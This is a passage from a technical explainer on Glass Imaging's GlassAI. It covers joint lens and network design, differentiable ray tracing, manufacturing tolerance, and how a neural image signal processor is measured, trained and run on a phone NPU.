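2. It forms a RAW image from a sharp photograph x. It blurs x with the PSF, keeps one colour per pixel, and adds noise: y = M(k(θ) ∗ x) + n, where M represents the colour filter array.
3. The network restores the picture: x̂ = N(y; w).
4. The computer measures the error, L, between x̂ and the original x.
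5. It changes both sets of numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error: θ ← θ − a × ∂L/∂θ and w ← w − b × ∂L/∂w, where a and b set the size of the step.

The fifth step requires the slope ∂L/∂θ, which is how much the error changes when a lens surface changes. By the chain rule, this is a product of simpler slopes:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂x̂ × ∂x̂/∂y × ∂y/∂k × ∂k/∂θ

Ordinary software for training networks calculates the first two factors, and the third comes from the blurring formula. The last comes from the lens simulation, which must therefore be differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how its output changes with every input. Most of ray tracing allows this. At each surface the ray bends according to Snell's law, and a small change in curvature moves its landing point by a small, calculable amount. Rays at the rim of the aperture are harder to handle because each one either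 passes through or hits the edge, so the amount of light in a simple simulation jumps as the opening grows.

Without a differentiable simulation, the computer would have to change one lens parameter at a time and rerun the simulation after each change. A lens with 100 parameters would need 101 simulations for a single step. Differentiation gives all 100 slopes with a few times the computation of one simulation.

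The best lens to pair with software may produce worse-looking pictures before processing. For example, one lens might preserve 60% of the contrast in a coarse pattern and none in a fine one, while another preserves 30% in both. Unprocessed pictures from the first may look crisper, but no software can recover the fine pattern from them. With the second lens, software can restore both patterns by multiplying their contrast by about 3.3, as long as the noise is low enough. Designers who judge the lens alone may choose the first, but optimising the lens for the finished picture can lead to the second.

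The photographs used as x must be clearly sharper than the pictures the simulated lens would take, because otherwise the error partly measures flaws in the originals. This requirement is easy to meet for a crude lens but gets harder as the lens improves.

### The ray tracer and the F/1 telephoto

Zemax, a program lens designers commonly use, can calculate diffraction accurately with Huygens' principle, which treats each point on a light wave as a source of new waves and adds them all up. *A Differentiable Wave Optics Model for End-to-End Computational Imaging System Optimization* (2024) describes this calculation as slow. Deep optics may repeat the simulation thousands of times. Cutting each step from 100 seconds to one would shorten a 10,000-step run from over 11 days to less than three hours.

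According to Aggarwal's slides, an in-house ray tracer that runs on graphics chips matches Zemax's precision and is about 100 times faster. The comparison covers the spots formed by rays alone and the PSFs that include diffraction. Speed matters especially for anamorphic lenses, which designers need to check across a quarter of the frame. They can check a round lens along a single radius because it behaves the same in every direction from its centre. *Anamorphic prime and zoom lenses* (2019) also notes that anamorphic designs take longer to optimise because more rays have to be traced.

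The speed claim is credible because graphics chips can trace many rays at once. DeepLens, a publicly available differentiable lens simulator, is advertised as running more than ten times faster with custom code for graphics chips, though that figure isn't a comparison with Zemax.

The slides then apply the tool to an anamorphic telephoto lens with an aperture of F/1. Compared with the F/2.6 telephoto cameras described earlier, an F/1 lens would deliver nearly seven times as much light to each square millimetre of the sensor, and its diffraction spot would shrink from 3.5 µm to 1.3 µm. The design is a direct attempt to get past what Li and colleagues call the telephoto physics wall. The difficulty is that simple spherical aberration would grow about 18-fold if the design were otherwise unchanged.

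Aggarwal shows contrast curves for the lens before and after joint optimisation, and sample pictures from the network alone, the jointly designed lens and network, and the original scene. According to the slides, the joint design recovers more detail. The slides have no table of results, so readers can't compare its average performance over many test scenes with that of other designs. The size of the gain would also depend on the starting lens, because a poor one leaves more room for improvement. Aggarwal describes the F/1 telephoto as a design made with simulation tools and gives no measurements from a finished lens.

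### Can a factory build such a lens?

Academic groups had developed the method before Glass Imaging described its own. In 2018 Sitzmann, Diamond and colleagues optimised a single optical element together with the software that removed its blur. Two papers from 2021 dealt with lenses that have many elements, as phone lenses do. Tseng, Mosleh and colleagues trained a differentiable network to imitate a lens simulator, while Sun, Wang and colleagues differentiated the ray tracing itself. In *The Differentiable Lens* (2023), Côté, Mannan and colleagues added the choice of glass to the optimisation and optimised the lens for recognising objects rather than for attractive pictures.

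All these methods optimise a lens in a computer, but a factory never reproduces the design exactly. Elements come out slightly too thick, off-centre or tilted. These errors affect every camera lens, but they can do more harm when the design relies on software. Suppose a lens is designed to preserve 10% of the contrast in a fine pattern, and the software multiplies it by ten. A copy that preserves 15% will give the restored pattern one and a half times the correct contrast, and edges may gain halos, while a copy that preserves 5% will give it only half. In a lens meant to preserve 60%, the same error of five percentage points changes the result by only 8%.

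A wide aperture also makes assembly harder. If the sensor sits 5 µm from the correct focus, the blur is about 5 µm divided by the F-number. That is 1.9 µm at F/2.6 but 5 µm at F/1, which is the width of nine 0.56 µm pixels. The F/1 telephoto would therefore need much more precise assembly or focusing than the lenses it is meant to replace.

Dai, Chen and colleagues wrote in *Tolerance-Aware Deep Optics* (2025) that research on deep optics usually overlooks errors in manufacturing and assembly. They included those errors in the optimisation. Ordinary deep optics minimises L(θ, w) for a perfect lens, while their method minimises the average of L(θ + e, w) over many random sets of errors e. The resulting lens may perform slightly worse when built without errors, but its performance should vary less from copy to copy. They tested the method in simulation and in real experiments. Each step requires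 more simulations, so a fast ray tracer is useful here too.

A simpler check is to simulate many imperfect copies of a finished design. Côté and colleagues included such an analysis in their supplement. It can show that a lens is too sensitive to manufacturing flaws to make, but it doesn't produce a less sensitive one.

Training the network on a range of imperfect lenses can also help it correct for variation between them. But the network then has to estimate from each picture how blurred that copy of the lens is, which brings back some of the ambiguity of blind deconvolution. Measuring every camera in the factory would remove much of that ambiguity but add time on the production line.

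Glass Imaging designed interlocking mounts to control rotation errors specific to anamorphic lenses. Rotating a perfect round element about its own axis has no effect, but rotating a cylindrical element by one degree introduces astigmatism equal to about 3.5% of its focusing power. The company's filing describes small projections on one lens mount that fit into gaps on the next, aligning the elements during manual or automated assembly. The mounts don't correct errors in the shape of each surface, which depend on the moulds.

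## How does GlassAI turn raw sensor data into a photograph?

GlassAI works with the lens and sensor a phone already has. Its neural network uses the RAW data to estimate what the scene looked like. This is difficult because it reverses the process by which a camera turns a scene into RAW data, although engineers understand the forward process fairly well.

### The equation to reverse

The camera's effect on a scene comes down to this:

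RAW = mosaic(blur(scene)) + noise

For a single pixel p, the equation is:

y(p) = Σ k_c(p, q) × x_c(q) + n(p)

Here c is the colour of the filter over the pixel, x_c(q) is the scene's brightness in that colour at point q, and k_c(p, q) is the share of the light from q that lands on p. Σ sums the light from every point q close enough to contribute, and n(p) is the noise. The simpler formula y = k ∗ x + n assumes one PSF for the whole frame, whereas k_c(p, q) varies with position and colour, as the PSF does in a real lens.

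*FlexISP* (Heide, Steinberger and colleagues, 2014) writes the same model as z = Ax + η. The list z holds the RAW values, x holds the unknown colours, the matrix A combines blur and mosaic, and η is the noise. For a 12-megapixel photo, z has 12 million values, but x has 36 million, three for each pixel. Even without noise, countless pictures would fit the data exactly, so any method needs a prior, as Bishop's earlier research did.

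Restoring faint patterns also amplifies noise, and the best compromise depends on how strong that noise is. Suppose the lens has reduced a pattern's contrast to a fraction K. The linear filter with the smallest average error, which Norbert Wiener worked out in the 1940s, multiplies the pattern by K / (K² + 1/S), where S is the power of the scene divided by the power of the noise at that fineness. For K = 0.1:

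| S | Multiplier | Contrast restored |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 100 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% |

In bright light the filter restores almost everything, but in very dim light it does not recover the pattern. Attar told CXOTalk about a similar shift. On a sunny day, he said, correcting for the lens matters more than removing noise, and in an ordinary room at home the two matter equally. At around 0.1 lux, which is close to darkness, noise is the main problem, and a phone owner would be glad to get one good megapixel out of 12.

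### Why the steps depend on one another

Wiener's formula assumes that every pixel has measured every colour, and that the noise in one pixel is unrelated to the noise in the next. RAW data don't meet the first assumption, because each pixel has measured only one colour. Demosaicing fills in the missing colours, but it makes the noise in neighbouring pixels related.

The simplest demosaicing method fills in a missing green value by averaging the four green neighbours. If each reading has noise σ, the average has noise σ/2, so the green channel becomes a checkerboard of noisier measured values and smoother estimated ones. A noise filter designed for equal noise everywhere can treat this pattern as texture. Removing noise first avoids the checkerboard, but then the filter must work on sparse, single-colour readings. Heide and colleagues concluded that the stages often have no natural order.

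Lens blur complicates both steps. Many demosaicing methods use green, the colour with the most readings, to find edges in red and blue. Chromatic aberration shifts the red and blue edges, which makes green a less reliable guide. Vishal Vinod of Glass Imaging makes this point in PetaPixel's *This is What Makes Glass Imaging’s Groundbreaking Photo Enhancing Tech Different*, saying that demosaicing can suffer if it ignores optical blur.

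Knowing the blur also helps remove noise. A noise filter has to stop averaging at edges, and Attar pointed out that the lens determines what an edge looks like. If a lens spreads even the sharpest edge over five pixels, a jump between two neighbouring pixels is probably noise.

Colour noise is a particular problem with small pixels, partly because some of the signal leaks into neighbouring pixels with different colour filters. Phones suppress the resulting speckles so strongly that fine coloured details fade. In PetaPixel's *New Neural Network Could Majorly Improve Smartphone Photography* (2023), Attar gave the example of threads. He said GlassAI's networks use a larger area of the picture to identify which pixels belong to the same thread, so they can remove the speckles without mixing in surrounding colours.

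### Inside the network

Li and colleagues describe a network that takes as input a single mosaicked RAW frame and a descriptor of each pixel's noise and exposure. It outputs an RGB picture of the same resolution, with all three colours at every pixel.

The descriptor is necessary because the same RAW value can be more or less noisy depending on the gain. At low gain, a value might represent 2,000 photons, with an uncertainty of 2.2%. At 16 times the gain, the same value represents only 125 photons, with an uncertainty of 8.9%. With the descriptor, the network can smooth the high-gain picture more than the low-gain one. Vinod described the same principle as adjusting the processing to the camera's ISO setting.

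The network consists mostly of convolutional layers. Each layer calculates every output value from a small patch of its input, often three by three positions, by multiplying the values in the patch by a set of weights and adding the results. It uses the same weights across the whole picture. Simple nonlinear steps, such as replacing negative values with zero, separate the layers. Without these steps, the layers would combine into a single fixed filter that processes a plain wall and the edge of a leaf in the same way.

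A small demosaicing front end first converts the single-colour readings into about 128 feature channels, which are maps of the picture that each respond to something different. Training determines what each channel responds to. One might respond to vertical edges and another to differences between red and green, but many have no simple description.

About six residual blocks follow. A residual block calculates a correction and adds it to its input:

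output = input + F(input)

The network therefore doesn't have to rebuild the picture at every stage. In *DeepISP*, Schwartz, Giryes and Bronstein (2018) tested a network without such shortcuts on the same kind of task. Training became unstable, and the final error was about a hundred times as large as with them.

Li and colleagues add "high-frequency attention gating", where "high-frequency" means fine detail. In a typical gate, the network calculates a number g between 0 and 1 for each part of the picture and multiplies its correction, F(input), by g, so output = input + g × F(input). The network can then correct strongly along strands of hair and barely at all in a clear sky, where sharpening would mainly bring out noise.

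The network has 45 to 50 convolutional layers and about 4.5 million parameters, the numbers set by training. Its blocks have a more complicated structure during training, and Li and colleagues convert them into plain convolutions afterwards. This works because convolution is linear, so two parallel branches with weights W₁ and W₂ give the same result as one branch with weights W₁ + W₂, since W₁ ∗ x + W₂ ∗ x = (W₁ + W₂) ∗ x. The merged network produces the same picture with less computation, which makes it easier to run on a phone.

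### Why the network needs a wide view

Each output pixel depends on an area of the RAW frame about 150 to 200 pixels across, called the receptive field. This area has to be wider than the PSF. The light from one point is spread over the whole PSF, so the network needs all of those pixels to recover it. But those pixels also contain light from other points, and the network needs pixels farther out to subtract that light.

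A one-dimensional example shows how quickly the area grows. Let each pixel record its own light plus half of its left neighbour's, so y₁₀ = x₁₀ + 0.5x₉. Recovering x₁₀ requires x₉, which in turn requires x₈, and so on:

x₁₀ = y₁₀ − 0.5y₉ + 0.25y₈ − 0.125y₇ + …

The blur covers only two pixels, but the weights do not fall below 1% until the eighth pixel. Colour further increases the number of pixels the network needs, because the Hex Bayer pattern repeats only every eight pixels. A field of 150 to 200 pixels contains some 19 to 25 repetitions in each direction, which gives the network many measurements of every colour.

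Schwartz and colleagues state that a stack of N three-by-three layers covers an area 2N + 1 pixels across, so 50 layers at full resolution would cover only 101 pixels across. GlassAI's wider field suggests that much of the network works on a coarser grid, where each step spans more of the picture. The published amount of computation also suggests this. At full resolution, 4.5 million weights would need about 4.5 million multiplications per pixel, but Li and colleagues report only about 0.9 million.

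Even 200 pixels is only about 1% of the width of a 200-megapixel picture. A convolutional layer uses the same weights everywhere, so the network gets no direct information about whether a patch is from a corner or the centre, although the PSF differs between them. Attar told PetaPixel in 2023 that the networks can correct aberrations at any location on the sensor. Engineers could achieve this by adding each pixel's position as an input, or by training the network on patches from all over the frame so that it estimates the local blur from the picture itself. Li and colleagues' network has no position input, and they simulated each camera's blur from one description of its lens errors, so their results don't show how well GlassAI handles blur that varies across the frame.

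### From one frame to a burst

Li and colleagues' multi-frame version aligns the frames of a burst, fuses them and restores the result. It uses the same core network and has 4.7 million parameters in total. They tested it on bursts of ten frames.

Merging ten aligned frames ideally cuts the noise power to a tenth. In the Wiener filter example, this would raise S from 100 to 1,000 and the restored contrast from 50% to 91%. A burst can therefore make a picture sharper as well as less noisy, if the software corrects the blur.

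Small hand movements can help too. If the picture shifts by four pixels on a Hex Bayer sensor, a detail that fell under a red block may now fall under a green one. The burst then contains a measurement of a colour that software would have to estimate if it had only one frame. Large movements, however, make the frames harder to align. According to a text on burst photography from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, phones favour identical short exposures because they limit motion blur and make alignment easier.

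The company has described the order of these steps in different ways. Aggarwal's *Computational Imaging* shows alignment as a separate step before the network, while Li and colleagues include alignment and fusion among the network's tasks. The descriptions may refer to different versions of GlassAI.

Attar said in 2023 that Glass Imaging trained separate networks for bright light, low light and zoom on each camera. A phone with four cameras would need 12. Optics and Photonics News later listed three GlassAI modules: Neural ISP, which corrects lens and sensor flaws; Neural Night, which removes noise from very dark pictures; and Neural Zoom, which creates a zoomed picture from a burst of RAW frames. Neural Night and Neural Zoom are probably the low-light and zoom networks Attar described. The noise descriptor may since have allowed one network to cover a wider range of light levels.

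Depending on the sensor, a zoomed photo may need only restoration, or it may also need new pixels. On a 200-megapixel sensor, a phone can crop the middle sixteenth of the frame for a 4x zoom and still have 12.5 million pixels. The network has to restore an image captured by very small pixels, but it doesn't need to create new ones. According to PetaPixel, the Honor 600's zoom crops its main camera in this way. On a 12-megapixel sensor, the same crop leaves only 0.75 million pixels. A larger picture requires super-resolution, which combines slightly shifted frames to estimate values on a finer grid. Li and colleagues' network does no upscaling, so it could restore the crop from the 200-megapixel sensor but couldn't enlarge the one from the 12-megapixel sensor.

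### What GlassAI leaves to phone makers

GlassAI usually produces a linear RGB picture, in which each value is proportional to the amount of light. Colour conversion, tone mapping and compression come afterwards. Restoring the picture first makes technical sense because the equation for blur adds up amounts of light, so it no longer holds once a tone curve has changed the values.

The founders also gave CXOTalk a commercial reason for leaving colour out. Attar said that if Glass Imaging sold the same colour processing to ten phone makers, their photos would all have the same colours, and colour is one way the brands set themselves apart. Tastes also differ between countries and change every few years. He said that five years earlier, leading Chinese phone makers had promoted very saturated colours while Apple and Samsung aimed for more realistic ones, and that the trend had since partly reversed.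 Leaving colour out lets a phone maker follow such changes without retraining the network. Bishop added that the company could supply tone and colour processing to customers who wanted it.

High dynamic range (HDR) processing keeps detail in both the bright and dark parts of a scene, but sources differ on whether it happens inside the neural network. Attar told Optics and Photonics News in 2025 that it did. In Aggarwal's 2026 slides, HDR fusion comes after the network, together with local tone mapping, which adjusts brightness separately in different areas.

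The video version includes more of the finishing steps. Glass Imaging's *GlassAI Enables Real-Time RAW Video Processing on Snapdragon® 8 Elite (Gen 5)* (2026), a press release, describes a network that processes RAW video one frame at a time and outputs finished RGB. The network works directly on data from sensors with Quad filters, where each colour covers a two-by-two block of pixels. Conventional systems often convert this data to an ordinary Bayer pattern first, which requires estimating some values before demosaicing.

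### Earlier attempts to replace the ISP

FlexISP replaced the chain of stages with one calculation in 2014, five years before Attar and Bishop founded their company. It did not use a trained network. For each photo, the program searched for the picture x that minimised:

½‖z − Ax‖² + Γ(x)

The first term measures how far x, after simulated blur and colour sampling, differs from the RAW data. The second penalises pictures that do not look like ordinary photographs, such as ones whose red, green and blue edges do not line up. The program alternated between improving the match with the RAW data and cleaning up the picture.

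Engineers could adapt FlexISP to a new camera mainly by changing A, but the program had to repeat its search for every photo. A neural network needs long training for each new kind of camera, but it can then process any photo in a fixed number of steps.

By June 2017, the patent application *Method and Apparatus of Neural Network Based Image Signal Processor* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2017) had described training a neural ISP on RAW images paired with the desired results. DeepISP followed in 2018. Its first stage removed noise and corrected colours locally, and its second calculated 30 numbers that defined one colour adjustment for the whole picture. Schwartz and colleagues trained it to reproduce a Samsung S7's own finished photos at normal exposure from the phone's RAW frames at a quarter of that exposure. Human raters preferred the results to Samsung's processing of the dark frames.

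A year later the sensor maker ON Semiconductor had its own version, *Deep Camera* (Ratnasingam, 2019), which combined the steps from defective-pixel correction to the final tone curve in one convolutional network.

In *Replacing Mobile Camera ISP with a Single Deep Learning Model*, Ignatov, Van Gool and Timofte (2020) had a more ambitious goal. They photographed the same scenes with a Huawei P20 phone and a Canon DSLR, then trained a network called PyNET to turn the phone's RAW data into pictures like the Canon's. Raters compared the results with the Canon photos on a scale where 2 meant worse and 3 meant comparable. PyNET scored 2.77 and Huawei's own ISP scored 2.56, although PyNET's pictures were slightly less sharp. The network had 47.5 million parameters, more than ten times as many as GlassAI's, and took 3.8 seconds to process a 12-megapixel photo on a data-centre graphics chip.

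A network's training targets limit what it can learn to correct. DeepISP's inputs and targets came through the same lens, so training did little to teach it to remove that lens's blur. PyNET's targets came through a much better lens, but the two cameras never framed a scene identically, so Ignatov and colleagues had to align the pictures and discard patches that matched poorly. In their 2026 study, Li and colleagues used simulated scenes without lens blur or noise as targets.

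### Neural ISPs in 2025 and 2026

Replacing the whole ISP was still the less common approach in 2023, when *ISP meets Deep Learning* found that 30% of the 27 papers it reviewed did so. Phone and camera makers usually add neural networks to a conventional ISP as isolated blocks, according to PetaPixel's *A Look at the 'World's First' Full AI-Based Image Signal Processor* (2026). That description comes from two companies selling a complete replacement, but it fits the abstract of *Transitioning to the Neural ISP*, which describes AI as beginning to replace or augment parts of the ISP.

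*DRIFT* (Majee, Ebenezer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Samsung Research America, describes a network that merges 11 frames, removes noise and demosaics them. A second network handles tone, and engineers can adjust the look of its pictures without retraining it. The team chose a mostly convolutional design, partly because some alternatives ran too slowly on phone chips. The split between two networks is close to GlassAI's, but the team's training targets for noise removal were merged long exposures from the same Galaxy S24 Ultra camera, which still contain the lens's blur.

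The two companies in PetaPixel's article are Visionary.ai, an Israeli startup, and Chips&Media, a Korean designer of chip components. In January 2026 they presented what they called the first full ISP to run entirely on an NPU, the part of a chip built for neural networks. The ISP is mainly for video and can still use conventional methods for exposure and white balance. The claim that it was first is doubtful, because eight days after the article appeared, Glass Imaging announced that its RAW video system was ready for production and said it had already demonstrated the system live at a Qualcomm event. Qualcomm works with Visionary.ai on night video.

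Academic researchers were working on other problems. Most learned ISPs need RAW images paired with finished pictures of the same scene, which are laborious to collect. *Lightweight Unpaired Smartphone ISP Transfer with Semantic Pseudo-Pairing* (2026) removes that requirement by matching RAW images with finished pictures of similar content. A network can learn a style of colour and brightness this way, but it cannot learn which fine details the lens has blurred by comparing different scenes. *Visual Autoregressive Priors for RAW-to-sRGB Image Signal Processing* (2026) uses knowledge from a generative image model. Glass Imaging says it tries to minimise this approach because such models can invent detail.

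Neural ISPs existed before GlassAI, which stands out for how closely Glass Imaging fits each network to one camera, a point Bishop stressed in PetaPixel's *Glass Imaging’s Incredible AI Tech Transforms Smartphone Image Quality* (2024). Ignatov and colleagues also trained PyNET on a single phone's pictures, but they presented it as an advantage that the network needed no prior knowledge of the sensor or optics, and they tried the trained network on a BlackBerry too. *RPBA-Net* (2026), another learned ISP, lists working across different devices as a goal for future research. Glass Imaging instead measures the lens and sensor together and trains a new network for each combination. Visionary.ai comes closest to this approach, with a custom network for each image sensor. If a phone maker put the same sensor behind two different lenses, Visionary.ai might be able to use one network for both, while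 GlassAI would need two.

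## How is the network fitted to one camera and run on its chip?

Bishop told CXOTalk that Glass Imaging measures a camera in a lab, trains a network for that camera, and then adapts the network to run efficiently on the device's own processor.

### Measuring the camera

The ordinary way to measure a lens's blur is to photograph a sharp edge. Engineers use a chart of black squares on a white background and take a RAW picture of it. They know that the printed edge is sharp, so any gradual change from black to white must come from the camera. Suppose the pixels across an edge read 0, 5, 30, 70, 95 and 100% of full brightness. The differences between neighbours are 5, 25, 40, 25 and 5%, which is how the lens spreads a thin line over five pixels. If w_j is the share of the light that lands j pixels from the centre, a pattern of lines that repeats every p pixels keeps this fraction of its contrast:

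contrast = Σ w_j × cos(2πj / p)

In this example, a pattern that repeats every eight pixels keeps 75% of its contrast, and one that repeats every four pixels keeps 30%. The edge also shows chromatic aberration. Attar described a greenish tint on one side of the edge and magenta on the other, and said simple calculations can convert the tints into a colour shift measured in pixels.

But one edge shows the blur at only one place in the frame and in one direction. The blur also changes with the stabiliser's position, focusing errors and the distance to the subject, which may be a few centimetres or tens of feet. The amount and colour of the light matter too. For example, five distances, nine stabiliser positions, three focusing errors, four light levels and three kinds of lamp make 1,620 combinations, and each requires measurements all over the frame. Attar guessed that one person would need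 about a year of full-time lab work to measure a single camera by hand, and would then have to work out what to do with the data.

Glass Imaging automated the job with robotics and its own control software. According to Attar, the lab measures the lens, the sensor and the interactions between them for every pixel, angle, type of light and amount of light, and collects terabytes of data. Someone spends 20 or 30 minutes setting up the device, then closes the door and leaves.

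These figures are plausible. At two bytes per pixel, a 12-megapixel RAW frame is 24 megabytes, so one terabyte holds about 42,000 frames. A machine could collect that many in two days by taking one every four seconds. Each exposure covers the whole frame, so including "every pixel" is less demanding than it sounds.

Noise needs a different measurement. Engineers commonly photograph an evenly lit surface many times and compare each pixel's average reading with how much the reading varies. To a good approximation:

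variance = a × average + b

Here *a* describes the shot noise at a given gain, and *b* describes the read noise. Repeating the test at each ISO setting shows how noisy any RAW value is likely to be. Glass Imaging has not disclosed whether its lab uses this method.

Measurement is most useful where the blur is hard to predict from the lens design. Attar's example was a selfie camera under a phone's screen. The screen acts as a diffraction grating and produces a messy PSF that conventional software can't easily correct. Measuring the PSF directly avoids having to model the screen's wiring. Attar said that Glass Imaging could put such a phone in the lab and get a "perfect image" out of it, but that is too strong, because the screen also blocks light and software can't recover the lost light.

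### Training without labels

To learn the correction, the network needs pairs of images, each made up of a RAW frame from the camera and the clean picture the network should produce from that frame. Li and colleagues write that the company typically gets these pairs from real cameras through its automated measurements, but they simulated the camera for their 2026 study.

The company's main secret is how it turns measurements into pairs. Attar told CXOTalk that the details of the lab were part of the "secret sauce", and had also declined to explain the training method to PetaPixel in 2023. The lab may photograph pictures whose exact contents the company already knows, such as prints or images on a screen. These would have to be much sharper than the camera can record, and software would have to align them with the RAW frames to a fraction of a pixel. Alternatively, the lab may measure the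 PSF and noise and use a computer to apply them to sharp photographs. This would allow far more varied scenes, but any error in the measured blur would train the network to make the wrong correction. The terabytes of data suggest that the lab takes a great many real exposures, though either method might need them.

Neither method requires people to label anything, so Bishop called the training "in a way" self-supervised. Li and colleagues describe it as standard supervised training. Both descriptions are reasonable, because every RAW frame comes with a correct answer, as in supervised learning, but that answer comes from the measurements rather than from a person.

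Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce its average error over all the pairs, as in deep optics, except that the lens stays fixed. In the 2026 study, each simulated camera had more than 11,000 pairs, and training took about 100,000 rounds of adjustment.

By a rough estimate, the full training would require about 6 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations if each round used 16 patches of 256 by 256 pixels. A graphics chip that sustained 50 trillion operations a second would finish in about three hours. Attar told CXOTalk that training takes from a few hours to a day or two, which is plausible for a network of this size.

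### Days of lab time or months of tuning

The company has given three figures for the whole process:

| Year | Source | Work covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Attar, to PetaPixel | "Entire training process" | A few days |
| 2025 | Attar, to CXOTalk | Measurement and training | Monday to Thursday |
| 2026 | Aggarwal's slides | From device to network ready to ship | 1–2 weeks |

Aggarwal's figure of one to two weeks is the latest and the longest, but it counts everything up to a network that is ready to ship, which probably includes porting, testing and correcting mistakes. Attar's four days cover up to two days in the lab and up to two of training, so the longer figure doesn't mean that the process slowed down. Aggarwal's figure is more useful to a phone maker planning a launch.

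Attar compared the four days with the months, perhaps six, that phone makers normally spend tuning a camera. They receive the first prototypes several months before launch, and a few hundred to a few thousand people then adjust the image quality. Aggarwal's slides refer to an unnamed competitor that employs thousands of engineers and devotes several months a year to similar work. In a 2024 blog post quoted by PetaPixel, Vinod wrote that the work takes so many people because a conventional ISP has many adjustable blocks, and engineers have to tune each one for every new phone and compare the results across different settings.

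All these numbers come from Glass Imaging, which was selling its network as a replacement for manual tuning. The two jobs also differ in scope, because tuning teams choose colours, tone, exposure and white balance too, and GlassAI leaves much of that to the phone maker. The network would replace the work on demosaicing, noise and sharpness, and someone would still have to check its photos. Even so, replacing months of manual adjustment with a week or two of mostly machine time would be a substantial saving. It would also let a phone maker change a lens late in development and retrain the network before launch.

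Attar added that the company could support thousands of projects at once. A lab rig that spends two days on each camera can handle about 180 cameras a year, and a flagship phone has four or five. Thousands of projects would need many more rigs, though perhaps not many more people.

### Does one network fit every copy of a phone?

No two copies of a lens are identical, so a network trained on one phone may correct photos from another phone of the same model less accurately. The founders have said little about this.

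Attar told CXOTalk that the drawback of the approach was having to train a network for every camera. His solution was to train quickly, which helps the company support many camera models but doesn't address differences between copies of the same model. Bishop said that manufacturers now control their lenses much better than they used to. Shivansh Rao, a machine-learning engineer at Glass Imaging, told PetaPixel in 2026 that the company trains on the actual PSF, sensor and noise "of that specific module". In the phone industry, a module can mean one physical camera or a design made by the million, so it is unclear which he meant.

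Rao must mean the design, at least for phones on sale. At even one day per phone, a single lab rig would need more than 2,700 years to get through a million phones. Li and colleagues simulated only one set of lens errors and leave "device-to-device variation" to future work, so their study doesn't measure how much that variation matters.

Working with a real phone, Chen, Lin and colleagues at Zhejiang University found in *Computational Optics for Mobile Terminals in Mass Production* (2023) that manufacturing errors change the PSF from one copy of a lens to another. In a perfectly built round lens, points on opposite sides of the frame have mirror-image PSFs. A tilted or off-centre element breaks this symmetry and can also reduce overall sharpness. Networks trained on the ideal design generalise poorly to lenses with these random errors.

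Their solution started with the known design of the lens. They photographed edges with several copies of the camera, then adjusted the surfaces, spacings and tilts of a simulated lens until the simulated edges matched the photographed ones. This gave them a "proxy camera" for each copy, which takes pictures close to the real ones, though its internal dimensions may differ from those of the real lens. The team used many proxy cameras to create training pairs, and trained a network whose layers adapt their weights to the picture they receive, so that one network could handle different copies.

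Chen and colleagues tested this on customised DSLRs and several copies of the Honor 20 Pro, a 2019 phone. Pictures from the different copies of the phone varied slightly before processing and were similar afterwards. This shows that a single network can handle ordinary variation between copies if its training includes that variation. The method requires the lens design, which manufacturers keep secret, according to Li and colleagues, but a phone maker that buys GlassAI could supply it.

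Glass Imaging might also get some of this tolerance from its existing measurements. The lab records how blur changes with focusing errors and stabiliser movements, so training presumably covers a range of blurs. This would help with copies whose sensor sits slightly too near or too far from the lens, but less with copies where a tilted element blurs only the left side of the frame. Measuring several copies of each model would address the problem more directly, but the company hasn't said how many it measures.

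Because individual phones vary, the company's sample photos may show GlassAI at its best. Attar described putting a physical iPhone in the lab and training a network for it. If that same phone took the sample photos, a customer's phone from the same production line might do slightly worse.

### Porting the network to a phone

A phone could run the network on its general-purpose CPU, its graphics chip (GPU) or its NPU. Bishop chose the NPU because it runs neural networks fast and uses little power. Phones had NPUs for several years before these processors could do this work. Attar said that early ones handled tasks such as finding faces or choosing the white balance, for which a thumbnail is enough. A 12.5-megapixel photo has about 160 times as many pixels as a 320-by-240 thumbnail. In 2023 Attar told PetaPixel that phones had been able to run such networks at full resolution for only about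 a year.

At one byte each, 4.5 million weights take up only 4.5 megabytes. The intermediate results are far larger. For a 12.5-megapixel photo, a layer with 128 channels at full resolution produces 1.6 billion values, or 1.6 gigabytes at one byte per value. At half the resolution in each direction, it would still produce 400 megabytes. Moving this much data to and from the phone's main memory after every layer would take time and drain the battery.

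Engineers usually avoid this by cutting the picture into tiles and running each one through several layers before starting the next tile. The tiles have to overlap, because pixels near an edge depend on pixels beyond it. With a receptive field of 200 pixels, a tile that produces 512 by 512 finished pixels needs a border of about 100 pixels on every side. If the chip processes each tile separately from start to finish, the borders nearly double the work. Larger tiles reduce this extra work but need more memory. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists "micro tile inferencing" among the NPU's features, which suggests that the chip supports this kind of processing.

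Networks are normally trained with 16- or 32-bit numbers, but NPUs run fastest with shorter ones. The Qualcomm chip accepts formats from 16 bits down to two. Shorter numbers save memory and power, but rounding can create visible bands in a smooth sky or spoil dark areas, where small differences matter most. Engineers can reduce these errors by simulating the rounding during training. Glass Imaging hasn't published the precision it uses. Laurent Gudemann, one of its machine-learning engineers, said only that the company adapted its training methods to Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips, and Rao said it had to rethink how data moves across the chip.

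The phone maker receives a software library with the trained networks for all of a phone's cameras. In 2025 Glass Imaging was offering the library for Qualcomm chips and had demonstrations running on iPhones and other devices.

Attar argued that the switch to AI also saves power. He compared an NPU running for a whole second with traditional algorithms running on a CPU or GPU for the same time. But much of a conventional ISP consists of circuits built for one task, which his comparison omits and which can be more efficient than any programmable processor. A better test would compare the energy needed for the same photo, and the company has not published one.

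### What a photo costs to process

Li and colleagues say their network needs about 0.9 trillion multiply-adds per megapixel, or about 11 trillion for a 12.5-megapixel photo. A multiply-add multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and nearly all the work in a convolution consists of these operations. The burst version uses 1.1 trillion per megapixel of finished picture, or nearly 14 trillion for a photo that size.

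Chip makers advertise speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, and normally count a multiply-add as two operations. Blackwood, in *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5*, expected the NPU in Qualcomm's flagship chip of late 2025 to reach 100 TOPS, and Beebom's *Qualcomm Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 announced* gives the same figure. That corresponds to 50 trillion multiply-adds a second. If the chip could keep up this speed without ever waiting for data, the single-frame network would take:

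| Task | Megapixels | Multiply-adds | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo, 12.5 megapixels | 12.5 | 11 trillion | 0.23 s |
| Photo, 50 megapixels | 50 | 45 trillion | 0.9 s |
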